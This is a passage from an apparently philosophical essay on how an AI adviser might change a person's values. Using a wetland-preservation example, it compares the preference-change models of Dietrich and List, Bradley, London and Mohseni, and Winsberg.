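The wetland agent and the neighbour end up with similar desires, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart from their choices alone. But if both then discover that preservation is not good, the wetland agent's V(A) falls to −4 and it again prefers to lose the wetland, while the neighbour's V(A) falls only to 6, which is still above 5.

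### Can every change of value be redescribed as learning?

A defender of conditioning could say that the neighbour did learn something, such as what it is like to stand among the reeds at dawn. If we divide the worlds finely enough, the change becomes an ordinary shift in credence about which kind of world the neighbour will get. Economists have often preferred such explanations because they leave people's basic tastes fixed.

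Dietrich and List think learning can explain some changes of preference but not all. Apart from the problem of unawareness, agents who only ever learned would always be consistent over time. Yet a man fighting alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he predicts that seeing wine would reverse his preference not to drink. Learning also rules out possibilities permanently, so it cannot easily explain why someone switches back and forth between two preferences as their surroundings change. We could cover such cases by adding ever finer possibilities, but we would then have to credit people with beliefs and preferences about all of them, which Dietrich and List find psychologically implausible.

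Their own model leaves beliefs out. An agent notices only some properties of its options, and has a fixed *weighing relation* that ranks combinations of properties. It prefers one option to another when the properties it notices in the first rank higher than those it notices in the second. Suppose a resident must choose between keeping the wetland, which shelters rare birds, and draining it for a farm, which would provide jobs. The resident's weighing relation ranks sheltering birds above providing jobs, and providing jobs above doing neither.

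| Properties the resident attends to | What counts for the wetland | What counts for the farm | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Nothing | Jobs | Farm |
| Jobs and birds | Birds | Jobs | Wetland |
| Birds | Birds | Nothing | Wetland |

The resident knew about the birds all along but was thinking only about jobs. By mentioning the birds, an AI can reverse the resident's preference without giving any evidence. The change is also reversible, since a speech about money might make the resident stop thinking about the birds. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's suggestion that paying blood donors can make them stop thinking about the good they do.

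Schwarz points out that multi-attribute utility theory, already a standard tool in decision analysis, also treats combinations of properties as the basic objects of preference. Dietrich and List add an account of how preferences change while the weighing stays the same. In a companion paper, *A model of non-informational preference change*, they represent options as points in a space with many dimensions, only some of which matter to the agent at a given time.

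An adviser in this model can direct the resident's attention, but the resident's own weighing relation determines the result, which is a reason not to call the change deference. The change may not be an improvement, because an AI could just as easily draw attention to something trivial. Dietrich and List let us compare the properties an agent attends to with those it *ought* to attend to, but a theory of rationality or morality has to supply the standard for that comparison.

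### Changing the values directly

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2008) sets out three models, each allowing more kinds of change than the last. Becker's thesis, named after the economist Gary Becker, is that we can explain behaviour in general by assuming that people maximise expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes. The first model, classical conditioning, allows only the agent's information to change. Jeffrey conditioning also allows changes in prior beliefs. Generalised conditioning adds changes in fundamental desires, so it can represent the neighbour.

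In generalised conditioning, the agent divides the possibilities into cells, S₁, S₂ and so on, and starts from new credences and new desirabilities for the cells. For any proposition B, it then calculates

V_new(B) = sum of [V(B ∧ S) − V(S) + V_new(S)] × C_new(S given B) over all cells S.

The first two terms preserve the differences in value within each cell. For example, let S be the cell in which the wetland is preserved although preserving it is not good. The neighbour's value for S has risen from −4 to 6. If adding a boardwalk was worth −3 in that cell, it is now worth −3 − (−4) + 6 = 7. The boardwalk is still worth 1 more than the cell's average, so the neighbour does not have to reconsider every detail.

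This makes the neighbour's new preferences coherent but does not justify them. The 6 is an input, and the formula would work equally well with 600. An agent could take the input from an AI, but the rule does not specify how far to trust the AI or when to change the number back. *The kinematics of belief and desire* treats such changes as judgements the agent makes, rather than the mechanical result of fixed desires plus information. This seems right as a description of deliberation, but it means that the formula cannot replace the likelihood ratio, which the wetland agent uses to decide how much weight to give the AI's word.

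Grüne-Yanoff doubts Bradley's model for different reasons. In *Preference change and conservatism*, he compares it with Sven Ove Hansson's approach, which revises preference orderings themselves using methods from the logic of belief revision. He objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic, omits an important mechanism of change, and does not use relevant information in the agent's own preferences, such as which options are similar and where the preferences are incomplete.

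### Refining one's values on advice

Agents may also be unsure what they value because they have not thought about their options in enough detail. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, illustrate this with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. They seem to be in conflict until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Once they distinguish different ways of dividing the orange, each can have the part they want.

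In the model, an agent begins with a coarse set of possible acts and refines one of them, A, into two more specific versions. It does not yet know how valuable or likely it will consider each version, but it has a probability distribution over what it might conclude. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values it will give the two versions, and let q be the probability it will give the first version, supposing A. London and Mohseni's *Refinement Reflection Principle* requires that

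V(A) = expected value of [q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂].

So the agent may expect its value for A to change, but it cannot expect a change in a particular direction. A second condition, *refinement uncertainty*, requires a continuous distribution over the possible conclusions, so that the two versions have no chance of being exactly equal.

The main theorem states that if the agent refines an act that is currently among its best, and refining costs nothing, then

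expected value of its best act after refining > value of its best act before.

In the proof, the value of choosing A before refining is a weighted average of the values of its two versions. After refining, the agent can choose the better version, whose value exceeds that average as long as the two values differ and both versions have some weight.

Suppose the wetland agent has heard the AI's praise, values preservation at 7.2, and can choose whether to open the wetland to visitors or close it. It expects reflection to show that one option is worth 9.2 and the other 5.2. For simplicity, suppose it thinks either is equally likely to be the better one. The average is 7.2, as the principle requires, but after reflecting the agent can choose the option worth 9.2. Reflection is worth 2, so the agent should reflect if doing so sacrifices less than that. If the council were going to choose instead,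 the agent would gain nothing, because the theorem depends on the agent being able to act on what it learns.

London and Mohseni also show that refinement can sometimes resolve a conflict between two values, such as compassion and honesty, by revealing an act that is best on both counts. Under further assumptions, refinement lets both players in certain zero-sum games expect to gain, and improves the expected outcome for both sides in a bargain.

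Refinement can come from "conversation and third-party counsel" as well as introspection, so an AI could help with it. Whether the agent defers to the AI depends on what the AI contributes. If the AI only points out that the wetland could be open or closed, and the agent works out what each is worth to it, the agent has not deferred. London and Mohseni seem to have this first case in mind, since they describe refinement as specifying more precisely the commitments an agent already endorses. If the agent also adopts the AI's figures of 9.2 and 5.2, it has deferred about value, and it needs a reason to trust those figures.

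The theorem does not supply that reason. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the AI tosses a coin to decide which version to call worth 9.2 and which to call worth 5.2, and the agent will adopt whatever it says. The agent's expected value for preservation is still 7.2, so the Reflection Principle holds. The agent also expects to gain 2, because it will choose the version that it then values at 9.2. But its choice will really be random. The theorem measures the gain by the values the agent will have after refining, so it supports taking advice only if the agent has grounds to think those values will be more accurate than its present ones. Total Trust in the AI's estimates would be sufficient grounds.

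The principle excludes one kind of manipulation. If the neighbour could foresee that the AI's description would raise V(A) from 3 to 8, the present value would not equal the expected future value, which would violate the principle. Anyone who can predict which way an adviser will shift their values, regardless of the merits of the case, should not treat the change as a refinement.

### Can an adviser hand over its values?

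It might be simpler for an AI to state its values in full, so that listeners could adopt them or allow for them. Winsberg (2024) argues in *Managing Values in Science* that scientific advisers cannot do this in practice. Many proposals for dealing with values in science assume that scientists can give the public a list of the values behind their work, or that the public can give scientists a list to use. Winsberg calls this packaging values for transfer.

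In his main example, you want to cross a road as a truck approaches, and you ask an expert on trucks whether you can make it. The expert's yes or no depends on when they think the truck will arrive and on how they weigh your being hit against your getting across. Telling the expert that you prefer to err on the side of safety would not help much, because they need to know by how much.

Real advice involves far more than one such comparison. Winsberg describes a model of how a minimum alcohol price would affect drinking and health in South Africa. The modellers divided drinkers into five wealth groups, but with ten, the model could have shown money moving from the poorest tenth of people to the next poorest tenth. Whether that is worth showing depends on how bad such a transfer would be compared with the benefit of the lives saved, and perhaps on whether the transfer happened now or in thirty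 years. Every choice in building the model raises questions of this kind, and the modellers may not be aware of how they have answered them.

Winsberg adds that values and credences are entangled, in that neither an adviser nor an observer can fully separate the contributions of values and credences to a decision. Suppose that in the wetland example an AI advises only "preserve it". If it shares the agent's values, its credence that preservation is good must be above 9/14, or about 0.64. If it thinks a bad preservation would be worth −20 instead of −4, its credence must be above 5/6, or about 0.83. A listener who does not know the AI's values cannot tell which threshold applies.

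Winsberg raises the possibility of letting the people affected take part in the decisions that go into the advice. He does not develop this into a proposal, and he warns that its problems may be at least as bad as those of packaging values. His argument against packaging is practical, and it is strongest against a complete transfer of values. He allows that rough knowledge would help. If an expert values your life 1,234 times as much as your getting across, and you value it 1,269 times as much, you cannot work out exactly what the expert would have advised using your values, but you can see that the advice is probably sound for you.

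An AI could also reduce the entanglement by answering hypothetical questions that fix the facts, such as whether a preserved wetland with a flooded road would be better than a farm with a dry road. Uncertainty about the flood would then not affect the answer. But no question can specify every later consequence, so the AI would still have to fill in the rest from its own beliefs. A few such answers may be enough for an agent deciding about one wetland, but an agent that wanted to replace its whole ranking of worlds with the AI's would need an answer for every pair of worlds it might have to compare.
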